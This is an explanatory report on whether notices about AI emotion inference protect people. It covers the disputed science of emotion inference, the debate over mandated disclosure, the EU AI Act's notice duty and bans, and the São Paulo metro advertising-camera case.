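# Do disclosures about AI emotion inference change user behaviour?

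## What emotion inference is and how a disclosure is meant to work

Emotion inference is any automated estimate of a person's emotional state from their face, voice, body signals, behaviour or text. Call centres, carmakers, toy makers, employers and social media companies use it or have tried it. The people it is used on often have no way of knowing. Noura Howell (2025), a researcher at Georgia Tech, says the technology has already shaped decisions in hiring, education, mental health and public safety, yet most people do not know it exists.

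Lawmakers have responded with disclosure, meaning information that the person affected receives because a law or a firm's own policy requires it. The EU's AI Act requires a notice for "emotion recognition systems", a term that covers only systems using biometric data such as face, voice, heartbeat or typing rhythm. Other laws require firms to tell users when they are talking to a machine. Lawmakers hope that people who know will refuse, go elsewhere or otherwise protect themselves. Hardly anyone has tested this in the field for emotion inference, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of notice. How far that evidence applies to emotion inference depends on what the software does and what a notice has to achieve.

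### How software estimates an emotion

In its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, describes emotion inference systems as working in steps. The system first takes in a source, such as text, audio or video. Software then typically reduces the source to measurable features, and a statistical model trained on labelled examples turns those features into a label or a score. Some models choose among categories such as anger and fear, while others place the person on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Fu (2025) covers both approaches in *Foundation of Affective Computing & Interaction*.

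The software reads faces by tracking points on a video image and measuring small muscle movements, such as a raised brow or a pulled lip corner. An everyday example is the "emotoy", a toy that responds to a child's facial and verbal expressions. Bakir and colleagues discussed emotoys with members of the British public for *On manipulation by emotional AI* (2024). For voices, the software measures features such as pitch, loudness and pace. CallFinder, for example, analyses the emotions of both customers and agents during calls, according to *Emotion AI will not fix workplace*, from the University of Michigan School of Information.

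A wearable device can use body signals, including heart activity, breathing and the skin's electrical response, to help its owner manage stress or mental health. A social media company needs no sensor to estimate a user's mood from the text of their posts, and it can use the estimate to choose what appears in their feed or which advertisements to show. Andalibi and Buss (2020), in *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, point out that the emotional content need not be explicit. A post saying "I'm depressed" is direct evidence, but researchers have also tried to detect depression from Instagram photographs without such a statement.

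### Why scientists dispute the estimates

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), is the best-known statement of the case against reading emotions from faces. It examines the "common view" that each basic emotion has its own facial configuration, so an observer can infer the feeling from the face. For this to hold, the link must be both reliable and specific. For example, people must usually scowl when they are angry and rarely scowl when they are not.

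Barrett and colleagues found weak support for reliability. A meta-analysis they cite pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, the expected facial configuration appeared in about 19% of emotional episodes, and its intensity had a correlation of 0.32 with a measure of the emotion. This is better than chance but far too weak for a diagnostic sign. Studies outside the laboratory gave similar results. In one, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters produced a "Duchenne" smile, the cheek-raising kind that psychologists had thought marked genuine happiness. Barrett and colleagues could say much less about specificity, because most studies do not report how often the configuration appears when the emotion is absent. As examples of poor specificity, they note that people can produce a Duchenne smile on purpose when they are not happy, and that such smiles often occur when people are signalling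 submission or affiliation.

The missing specificity figures matter a great deal, because software has to reason backwards, from the face to the emotion. By Bayes' rule:

P(angry | scowl) = P(scowl | angry) × P(angry) / P(scowl)

Barrett estimates that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, in a summary for the Association for Psychological Science, *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver is angry a tenth of the time and scowls during a tenth of the remaining time for other reasons, such as bright sun. A scowl would then indicate anger only about 22% of the time. Real systems combine many features and may do better, but their accuracy still depends on how common anger is and how often the same signals appear without it.

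Figures for "accuracy" are also hard to interpret because no instrument measures an emotion such as anger directly. Researchers rely on participants' reports, observers' judgements, or their own view of what a situation ought to provoke. A system that scores 90% has therefore agreed with those judgements 90% of the time, and Barrett and colleagues object to calling such agreement accuracy. They add that changes in the autonomic nervous system, which governs heart rate and sweating, do not reliably distinguish emotion categories either, which is a problem for wearables as well as cameras. Their review does not settle whether emotions can be reliably inferred from text.

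Newer studies have added evidence but not settled the argument. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), however, applied machine learning to 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and reports 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Barrett and colleagues never denied that faces carry information. A pattern that holds across thousands of videos may still be a poor basis for judging what one person feels at a given moment.

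Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori, in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (2023), write that the science of emotion expression is still under debate and call for more attention to movement, the whole body and context. Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, in *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (2025), describe emotion AI as "contested for its validity, bias, and accuracy".

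People would still need protection if emotion inference became more accurate. In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, the philosopher Lydia Farina distinguishes the danger that a system has too little information about people and labels them wrongly from the danger that it has too much and lets its operator manipulate them. A notice that only mentions "emotion analysis" does not help people tell which danger they face.

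### What people think, and what they do

People generally dislike emotion inference once researchers explain it to them. Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 American social media users, who regarded emotions as intimate, vulnerable and open to manipulation. Many found emotion recognition invasive or frightening. The sample was small and several participants already had privacy concerns, but larger surveys have found similar unease. In an earlier British survey by Andrew McStay, which Andalibi and Buss report, 50.6% were uncomfortable with emotion recognition, 30.6% were comfortable if the data were anonymous, and only 8.2% were comfortable with inferences linked to them personally. Bakir and colleagues ran ten focus groups with 46 people and then surveyed 2,068 UK adults, large majorities of whom were concerned about manipulation through social media and emotoys.

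The University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025) describes a US survey of nearly 600 people about 11 uses of emotion inference, from job interviews to children's toys. Comfort was low for every use, even health care, where it was highest. People with disabilities were less comfortable than others. The university's account is contradictory about ethnic minorities, so it is hard to draw a conclusion about them. Experts share some of this unease. McStay (2020) interviewed more than 100 regulators, companies and campaigners, ran a national survey and a workshop, and saw a weak consensus on the need for privacy, though people held it for different reasons.

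None of this shows that a notice would protect anyone. Studies of disclosure often run together three outcomes that need separate measurement:

- **Awareness or attitude.** The person now knows about the practice, or thinks differently of it.
- **Any behaviour change.** The person does something different.
- **Protective change.** The person does something that lowers their exposure to harm.

The interviews by Andalibi and Buss mostly concern the first. Participants expected to post less, post more vaguely or stop using a platform if it inferred their emotions, but the researchers caution that people may not do what they say they will.

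The difference between the second and third outcomes is just as easy to miss. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) illustrates it with nutrition labels on biscuits. Shoppers might ignore the label, switch to a biscuit with less sugar but more saturated fat, or switch to a healthier biscuit and eat far more of it. The label succeeds only if their diet as a whole improves. People subject to emotion inference can also change their behaviour without benefiting. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) describes how the technology can enforce a cheerful display, so that workers smile while feeling sad or upset. A researcher who counted smiles after a notice would record a large effect. But the worker might get a better score while under more strain, so the researcher would also have to measure harm to know whether the worker was better off.

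### The steps from notice to protection

A bank might use software to score callers' voices for anger. For a notice to help a caller protect themselves, six things have to happen.

1. The notice reaches the caller (D, for delivered). A recorded message plays before the conversation starts.
2. The caller notices it (N) and is not hunting for an account number at the time.
3. The caller understands it (U). "We use analytics to improve quality" would probably fail here.
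4. The caller judges it relevant (R), perhaps because the score could affect how staff treat a complaint.
5. An acceptable alternative exists (A), such as an option to speak to the bank without the analysis and without a longer wait.
6. The caller takes it, and the harm goes down (H). If the software keeps scoring anyway, pressing the button achieves nothing.

By the chain rule of probability, the share of people who get all the way through is:

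P(protected) = P(D) × P(N | D) × P(U | D, N) × P(R | D, N, U) × P(A | D, N, U, R) × P(H | D, N, U, R, A)

The vertical bar means "given that". So the second term is the chance of noticing the message among callers who received it, the third is the chance of understanding it among those who noticed it, and so on.

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the product cannot exceed the smallest term. If one caller in twenty notices the message, at most one in twenty gains protection by this route, however clear the wording or easy the opt-out. If there is no alternative, the product is zero. Improving a step that is already strong helps little. Raising delivery from 90% to 100% improves the result by about a ninth, while raising attention from 5% to 10% doubles it.

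When an experimenter has volunteers read a notice and then tests their comprehension, the result measures understanding among people who had to read it. Multiplying that figure by the rate at which another population notices such messages can give the wrong answer, because people who notice a message unprompted may differ from those who do not. An average can also hide a rate near zero for one group. For example, most adults may understand a notice that means nothing to a child playing with a toy.

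The formula doesn't account for people who would have avoided the service anyway, so the effect of the notice is the difference between protection with it and protection without it. The formula also leaves out people whom a notice can make worse off, such as the worker who starts masking. Evaluators have to weigh the harm to them against the benefit to the people the notice helps.

### When the duty changes the firm

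Fung and colleagues describe an "action cycle" in which a firm discloses information, users change their choices, and the firm notices and changes its practice. Their clearest example of success is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County. Since 1998, restaurant managers there have had to post the letter grade from their latest inspection in the window. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Hygiene improved, even for diners who never looked at the grades, and hospital admissions for food-related illness dropped significantly.

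This second route, the discloser response, changes the arithmetic. Let f be the probability that the duty leads the firm to drop the harmful practice, and u the probability that a person gains protection through the six steps if it does not. Then:

P(protected overall) = f + (1 − f) × u

When u is close to zero, nearly all the protection comes from f. This matters most for people who are unlikely to notice or understand a disclosure, because f does not depend on their attention.

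For disclosure to change a firm's behaviour, enough customers must react, the firm must expect them to, or some other group must apply pressure. Fung and colleagues cite mortgage lending and toxic pollution, where disclosure helped community organisations press for better practices. A company that has to announce emotion inference might decide that the feature is not worth the embarrassment, or it might keep the feature and describe it in blander terms. Fung and colleagues observe that disclosure gives firms a less clear signal than a fixed standard does, and leaves both users and firms free to do nothing.

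### Two views of mandated disclosure

Scholars disagree about whether mandated disclosure can be expected to work at all. The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that it cannot. They criticise a regulatory technique in which a lawmaker requires one party to give another a standard package of information so that the second can choose well, though they do not claim that information never helps anyone. After collecting several hundred such requirements from the statutes of three US states and surveying empirical research on loan terms, medical consent, contract small print and other fields, they conclude that the technique regularly fails. They think failure is built into it, because success takes an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, disclosers and recipients. Even where disclosure seems to succeed, they think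 its costs generally exceed its benefits, and they worry that it drives out better regulation. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote more bluntly in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

Fung, Graham and Weil describe themselves as sceptics who became pragmatists. They studied 18 policies, eight of them in depth, and found both costly failures and clear successes. They argue that information works when it becomes part of decisions people already make. It has to help with a goal the person has, fit the way the person normally decides, and be easy to understand. A grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions when someone is choosing where to eat. The safety data sheets that US employers must provide on hazardous chemicals do much worse. One study found that workers could understand only about 60% of the contents, and many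 workers find it daunting to change jobs or persuade a manager to use different chemicals. Fung, Graham and Weil's Transparency Policy Project also lists gaming by firms and the lack of real choice among the obstacles.

Both sides think disclosure works only when every condition in a chain is met. They disagree about whether those conditions are rare by nature or whether a careful designer can bring them about. Neither body of evidence quite settles this. Fung and colleagues chose their cases, so the cases cannot show how often disclosure succeeds in general. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's three main examples are complicated decisions that come with a great deal of text, unlike a single letter on a door. *Defending Disclosure*, a reply in The Regulatory Review, argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure does seem to work.

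Disclosures about emotion inference fall on both sides of this divide. A notice to employees is much like the chemical data sheet, since it describes an unfamiliar risk to people who cannot easily leave. A plain label on a toy or a wearable is closer to the restaurant grade, because the buyer is already comparing products and can pick another one. But the restaurant grade includes an inspector's verdict, whereas a notice of emotion inference usually states only that the practice exists, so the buyer has to judge whether it is bad.

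### Notice as something firms owe

Another argument for notice is that a firm owes people an explanation when it estimates their emotions and treats them differently as a result, even if the explanation would not change their behaviour.

Farina's account of manipulation supplies a reason for legal notices, though she does not discuss them. A friend who knows you want to run more and texts to suggest a morning run influences you openly. Iago's influence on Othello is manipulative because Othello cannot find out the real reasons for what Iago says and does. For Farina, the wrong lies in keeping someone from finding out those reasons, whether through carelessness or intent. A customer is in a position similar to Othello's when a company adjusts an offer to their mood without telling them.

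This argument requires a firm to do more than put a sentence in a document that nobody opens, because a notice that people never see or cannot follow leaves the reasons as hidden as before. In terms of the formula, it requires only the first three steps. Bakir and colleagues draw on earlier work holding that persuasion avoids manipulation only if it is both informed and freely chosen. By that standard, a notice is not enough for a worker who understands it but cannot afford to resign. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's worry about crowding out also applies here. A legislature that requires notice instead of limiting the practice may give people the explanation they were due but leave them more exposed than a limit would have.

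## The European Union's duty to tell people about emotion recognition

Article 50(3) of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires an organisation that uses an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. The same duty covers biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups such as age bands using their faces or other bodily data. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority.

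### Who must tell whom, and what

The duty falls on the deployer, which is the organisation using the system under its own authority, and not on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market. The European Commission takes authority to mean responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. A bank that analyses its callers' voices is therefore a deployer, even if contractors run the software for it. The bank's individual employees are not deployers. If the bank hires an outside call centre and has no say in whether the centre uses such software, the call centre is probably the deployer. Organisations outside the EU also have the duty if they foresee that the system's output will be used in the EU.

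Consumer products fit this scheme less well. People who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so the duty does not fall on someone who buys a mood-tracking watch or a parent who buys a toy that infers emotions. The manufacturer is the provider, and Article 50(3) binds it only if it is also a deployer. It may well be one if it runs the analysis on its own servers as a continuing service. But if all the analysis happens on the device and the company never handles the data, it is unclear who, if anyone, must give the notice.

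Deployers must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children. The duty applies whether the software works live or on recordings, so a company that analyses last month's calls must give callers the same notice as one that analyses calls as they happen.

The notice can be very short. The AI Act requires the deployer to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating, but not to give its reasons or mention other purposes for which the system uses the information, although data protection law requires both. The European Commission gives the example of a pop-up in the centre of the screen before a computer game starts, indicating that the game records the player's face and captures their emotions. Its example for biometric categorisation is a visible notice at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors by age. Article 50(3) does not require a way to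 refuse, and neither example includes one, though a player who objects can close the game and a visitor can stay out of the room.

Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information in a "clear and distinguishable manner", no later than their first exposure to the system, and in a form that meets any accessibility rules that apply to the service. The Commission takes "clear" to mean noticeable, accessible and easy to understand, and "distinguishable" to mean easy to tell apart from other information and from the surroundings. A notice fails this standard if people can easily miss it in normal use, for example because it appears only in a manual, under layers of menus or in the terms of use.

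Deployers can otherwise inform people through writing, speech, standard icons or a combination, depending on the place, the audience, the length of the exposure and whether they already have a way of contacting the people concerned. Each new person has their own first exposure, so a shop has to inform new customers even if it has informed earlier ones. It is less clear whether someone monitored for months needs a reminder. The Commission treats continuous exposure as a factor in choosing the form of the notice, but sets no interval for reminders.

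A footnote sets more specific requirements for children. When they are part of the target audience, the notice must be simple, succinct, suited to their age and in an official language of the country concerned. It must also be engaging, perhaps with graphics, videos or characters, and children should receive it gradually so that they remember it. This is much more demanding than a single sentence before a game, and it is the only part of the guidance on emotion recognition notices that deals with whether people remember the notice.

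Deployers may in certain cases add the notice to the information they already give under data protection law. This could undo much of the benefit of Article 50(5), because firms usually put that information in a long privacy policy. A sentence buried there would presumably fail the "distinguishable" test, but a deployer that wants as few people as possible to notice it could argue otherwise.

### What counts as emotion recognition

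The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. For details, the July guidelines refer readers to separate guidelines on high-risk systems, which were still a draft at the time. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. That version does not seem to have appeared by early December, so the boundaries below could still change.

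The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "biometric data" broadly. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, limits the term to data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification, but the AI Act does not have this condition. A camera that detects an angry face without identifying the person can therefore be an emotion recognition system. Biometric data can come from gait, gaze and brain activity, as well as the face and voice. The table gives the draft's main examples.

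| System | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre software that judges from customers' voices whether they are happy or angry | Yes | It infers emotion from the voice |
| A watch that tells its wearer they seem sad or bored | Yes | It uses voice or heart rate, and it does not matter that only the wearer sees the result |
| Cameras that look for an aggressive mood in a concert crowd | Yes | They screen individuals' faces, voices and movements |
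| Police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" | Yes | They infer anger from physical cues |
| Software that infers emotion from how someone types | Yes | Typing rhythm is biometric |
| Software that infers emotion from what someone types | No | The content of text is not biometric |
| A car that detects a drowsy driver | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| A broadcaster's count of how often its presenters smile | No | It records an expression without inferring a feeling |

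Several of these distinctions are narrow. A system that detects frowns falls outside the definition unless someone uses the frown to infer annoyance. A car camera that detects drowsiness also falls outside it, but would be covered if it looked for anger too. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, points its clients to the Commission's warning that a company cannot avoid the definition by calling its output an "angry attitude" instead of an angry emotion.

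The duty's most important limit is that it excludes text. If a lonely person rings a helpline that uses software to estimate distress from the voice, the operator has to tell them about the software. Article 50(3) does not apply if the same person types the same words to a chatbot that infers loneliness from the content. The Commission's example is software that judges the tone of an article, but its reasoning would apply equally to private messages. It would also exclude most of the inferences from posts that alarmed the social media users Andalibi and Buss interviewed.

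The duty can seem arbitrary to users of companion chatbots. The European Commission notes that the Act does not specifically class language-based companions as high-risk, but says they may become so if they are meant to infer emotions from voice or video calls. A user who switches from typing to talking might therefore start to receive a notice about emotion recognition, even though the company had already been estimating their mood from their messages. While they were typing, the Act would entitle them only to know that they were talking to a machine.

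A call centre could also use the gap by transcribing its calls and running the emotion analysis on the words alone. The transcription software would process callers' voices, but the draft's reasoning suggests that the call centre would not have to notify them, because it would infer their emotions from text. Callers would then lose the notice without gaining any protection from the analysis.

### Sixteen months without the high-risk duties

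In the Act as first passed, the notice was one of many safeguards. The Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk almost everywhere it does not ban it, and the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on the same day as the notice, 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and the other stand-alone uses on the Act's high-risk list. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date.

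The official reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The notice duty did not depend on these standards and started on time.

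The postponed duties cover much that a notice leaves out, requiring providers to manage risks, examine their data for bias, document the system, design it for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. These requirements matter because the scientific basis of emotion recognition is disputed. The European Commission lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability among the technology's shortcomings, and Barrett and colleagues made similar criticisms in 2019. Until December 2027, the AI Act requires deployers to tell people that a system is running, but it does not require anyone to show that the system works or to warn people that it may not.

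High-risk status also brings further duties to inform people:

- Under Article 26(11), a deployer that uses a system on the high-risk list to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, add that the information should include the system's purpose and the type of decision.
- Under Article 26(7), an employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace.
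- Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision that rests on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

A customer who learns that an anger score affects how a bank handles complaints has more reason to act than one who learns only that "emotion recognition is in operation". Articles 26(7) and 26(11) start to apply in December 2027. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the classification rules that Article 86 depends on, so in practice probably nobody can use it against an emotion recognition system before December 2027.

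Some deployers, mainly public bodies and private firms that provide public services, will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

Providers can claim an exemption from high-risk status if their system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Emotion recognition systems are unlikely to qualify, because the exemption never covers profiling. Profiling means automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, and it is hard to infer a person's mood without evaluating them. Osborne Clarke says the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

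Older systems are a bigger problem. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that the cut-off applies to the type and model, not the individual unit, so a vendor that sells one copy of a voice analyser in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes, even ones that would improve the product.

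The European Commission says that this concession does not extend to the notice duty, which binds deployers of both old and new systems. This reading is sensible, since otherwise the duty would apply to hardly any emotion recognition system now in use. However, the wording of Article 111(2) is broader, because it covers when "this Regulation shall apply to operators of high-risk AI systems" and does not single out the high-risk chapter. A deployer accused of failing to give notice could argue in court that the concession covers the notice duty too, and the Commission's non-binding guidelines would not settle the question.

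### What data protection law adds

Until the high-risk rules apply, the GDPR provides most of the protection that they would otherwise give. The amended AI Act confirms that EU data protection law continues to apply. When a company analyses the voice or face of an identifiable person, it needs a legal basis such as consent or a legitimate interest. It must tell the person why it is using the data, on what basis and for how long. The person can ask for a copy of the data, and can object if the company relies on its legitimate interests. If the processing is likely to pose a high risk, the company must assess that risk beforehand. National regulators had used data protection law against emotion analysis before the AI Act existed.

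The GDPR is more useful to a caller than Article 50(3), because it can give them a right to make the company stop. Its special protection for biometric data applies only when a company uses the data to identify someone, so a score for anger may receive only ordinary protection. A score for depression would probably count as health data and receive more. Callers learn that the system exists from a short notice at the start of the call, but the reasons for using it and the right to object may be in a document on a website. To protect themselves, callers need someone to connect the notice to that document, and Article 50(3) does not require the deployer to do so.

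The GDPR covers inferences from text when the text belongs to an identifiable person. If a company infers people's mood from their messages, any right they have to know about it usually comes mainly from the GDPR.

### The bans

The EU decided that notice was not enough for some uses and banned them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and education, harmful manipulation, and harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities. These three bans have applied since February 2025, well before the notice duty.

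Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, unless the purpose is medical or related to safety. In guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission read the ban as covering job applicants as well as employees. It also read the ban as limited to biometric data, so the ban, like the duty to tell people, does not cover emotions inferred from text. The Commission read the exceptions narrowly, so a system that monitors workers' general stress levels does not qualify, even if the employer calls it a health measure.

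Some call-centre software, such as CallFinder's, analyses the emotions of both the customer and the agent during the same call. Under the AI Act, analysing the customer's emotions is lawful as long as the customer receives a notice. Analysing the agent's emotions is illegal unless it has a medical or safety purpose, even if the agent receives a notice. The difference makes sense because a notice protects people only if they can act on it, and an agent who objects has to risk their job, whereas a customer may be able to hang up and go elsewhere.

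The ban on emotion recognition at work does not cover systems used for medical or safety reasons, and workers often cannot refuse them. The draft guidelines class these systems as high-risk, but that gives workers little extra protection before December 2027. Until then, workers have the notice that the system is in use, data protection law and any protections in their national employment law.

A ban also ends emotion recognition wherever employers obey it. Suppose, for illustration, that the employers of 90% of workers obey the ban, while a notice would lead to protection for only 2%. Even a poorly obeyed ban would protect more workers than an excellent notice if those workers cannot leave their jobs.

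The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability are wider in one respect, because they apply even without biometric data. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A chatbot that infers despair from typed messages and uses it to sell a ruinous loan could fall under either ban.

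However, both bans apply only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A shop that shows slightly more expensive products to cheerful customers would probably fall outside both bans. Article 5(1)(b) also doesn't list distress or loneliness as vulnerabilities, so a recently bereaved adult with no disability and a comfortable income may not count as vulnerable under that rule. For the many uses that are neither harmless nor significantly harmful, the main protections are the notice and the GDPR, and the notice isn't required if the software reads only text.

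The table compares the rules. Each fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company.

| Rule | In force | What it does for the person affected | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of emotion recognition | Since August 2026 | Tells them that the system is operating | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Ban at work and in education | Since February 2025 | Stops the practice, except for medical or safety reasons | €35 million or 7% |
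| Bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerability | Since February 2025 | Stop uses likely to cause significant harm | €35 million or 7% |
| GDPR | Since May 2018 | Requires a legal basis and reasons, and gives some rights to object | €20 million or 4% |
| High-risk duties | From December 2027, with exceptions for older systems | Require testing, human oversight and information about decisions | €15 million or 3% |

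The European Commission states that a deployer can give the notice Article 50(3) requires and still break the Article 5 bans or data protection law.

### The police exception and enforcement

Deployers do not have to tell people about systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, provided there are safeguards for other people's rights. This exception is looser than the other crime exceptions in Article 50, which require a law that expressly authorises use without transparency. The European Commission considers it enough for emotion recognition that the general rules on police powers permit its use.

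A person whom an officer's body camera has flagged as aggressive may therefore never find out. This is one of the cases where a wrong inference could do the most damage, but a notice would help little because people usually cannot walk away from the police. The Commission ties the exception to the powers of law enforcement authorities, so a private concert organiser that screens a crowd for aggression on its own behalf would presumably have to put up signs.

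A company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for a missing or inadequate notice. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of a fixed sum and 3% of turnover, so one with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, which the EU calls small mid-caps. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

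National market surveillance authorities handle most cases. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and those that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, such as a chatbot that uses its maker's own language model. It can act against a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. A bank that buys voice analysis from a vendor would therefore answer to a national authority, while a very large social network that built its own would answer to the AI Office. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, even if the system did not affect them.

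It is unclear whether any authority has opened a case about an emotion recognition notice. The duty is only four months old, and officials have had other work. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, while member states were comparing their experience of market surveillance and the prohibited practices. Until there are decisions or fines, nobody can say how bad a notice has to be before an authority treats it as a breach.

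### Awareness as the legal aim

In its guidelines, the European Commission cites recital 132 of the Act and says this duty is meant to make people aware that they are exposed to systems that can intrude on their privacy. Elsewhere it says that information about AI will help people make informed decisions. It does not claim that they will decide differently or come to less harm.

The legal standard matches the narrower aim. A notice has to get through six steps before it protects anyone, and Article 50(5) covers the first three (delivery, noticing and understanding) quite well. A deployer that followed the guidelines faithfully would do much better on these than one that relied on its privacy policy. But Article 50(3) does little for the other three steps. A notice without reasons does little to help people judge whether the system matters to them. The deployer does not have to offer an alternative,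 and nothing in the article ensures that a person who objects ends up better off.

Success at awareness could therefore look impressive and protect very few people. Imagine that every caller to a bank receives the notice, 60% notice it and 80% of those understand it. About 48% of callers are now aware, which an official could reasonably report as a good result. Suppose next that a quarter of the aware callers think the matter relevant to them, a fifth of those have an acceptable alternative, and half of that group take it and avoid some harm. The share of callers protected is then:

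0.48 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.012

This is about one caller in eighty. The figures are invented, but the gap between 48% and 1.2% comes from steps that the notice duty does not cover. A regulator that measured only awareness would miss this gap.

Article 50(3) also does not meet the standard of those who think firms owe people an explanation, because the deployer can withhold its reasons for using the system. If a bank tells callers that software is scoring their voices, but not that the bank makes worse offers to anxious people, they are only slightly better informed than before.

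The duty may achieve more through its effect on firms than on users. Journalists, consumer groups and regulators can see a notice that callers ignore, and any of them can complain. Some firms may give up the technology rather than announce it. Others may keep the inference but avoid the notice, by analysing transcripts instead of voices or by claiming to measure fatigue. The law would have changed firms' behaviour in both cases, but only giving up the practice would protect anyone. It is too early to know which response is more common. The best available evidence on how firms behave comes from deployments that people discovered without a proper notice.

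## Deployments that read emotions without proper notice

Courts and regulators have examined two deployments in detail, one that used advertising displays on the São Paulo metro and one that analysed calls to a Hungarian bank. Article 50(3) applied to neither. Neither operator disclosed the emotion analysis, so there is no evidence from these cases of how people behave once they know about it. The cases still show why people may never receive a notice, and what choices they would have had with one.

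### The advertising doors in São Paulo

In April 2018, ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, introduced "interactive doors" that displayed advertisements. Cameras in the doors detected the faces of people looking at the advertisements and estimated their emotion, gender and age, according to Biometric Update's *Metro facial biometrics emotion gender detection system legitimacy disputed in Brazil court*. Access Now, a digital rights group, says this allowed the company to personalise future advertisements.

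The fullest account of ViaQuatro's system, which covered seven stations, is a first-instance judgment of 7 May 2021 by Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição, issued under the heading of the São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021). ViaQuatro told the court that the doors counted people and measured how long they stayed and paid attention, along with their gender, age group and emotions. The company insisted that the system produced only statistics, stored no images and identified nobody.

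Idec, a Brazilian consumer institute, sued in August 2018. It wanted the company to stop collecting the data and to introduce a tool to inform passengers and obtain their express consent, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022). Idec also asked for at least R$100 million in damages.

The court issued an interim order giving ViaQuatro 48 hours to switch off the cameras, with a penalty of R$50,000 for each day of delay. At Idec's request, it then required the company to cover the lenses with stickers. ViaQuatro reported that it had complied and asked whether it could still use the screens for advertising. The court confirmed that it could, because the order applied only to the cameras.

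In the final judgment, Judge Conceição treated it as undisputed that ViaQuatro had never warned passengers, before or after filming them. This breached their right to clear information under Brazil's consumer code. The company's main defence was that it detected faces without recognising them. The judge answered that even detection seems to involve biometric data, which Brazilian law treats as sensitive, and that ViaQuatro needed passengers' specific consent. The judge also noted that the cameras filmed children, whom the law protects more strongly.

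ViaQuatro failed to prove that it stored nothing. It offered an expert report from an earlier lawsuit by three individuals, but the judge excluded it because Idec had not had a chance to question the expert. The expert had also tested identical equipment, not the doors themselves. If passengers had read on a platform sign that the cameras kept no images, they could not have checked whether this was true.

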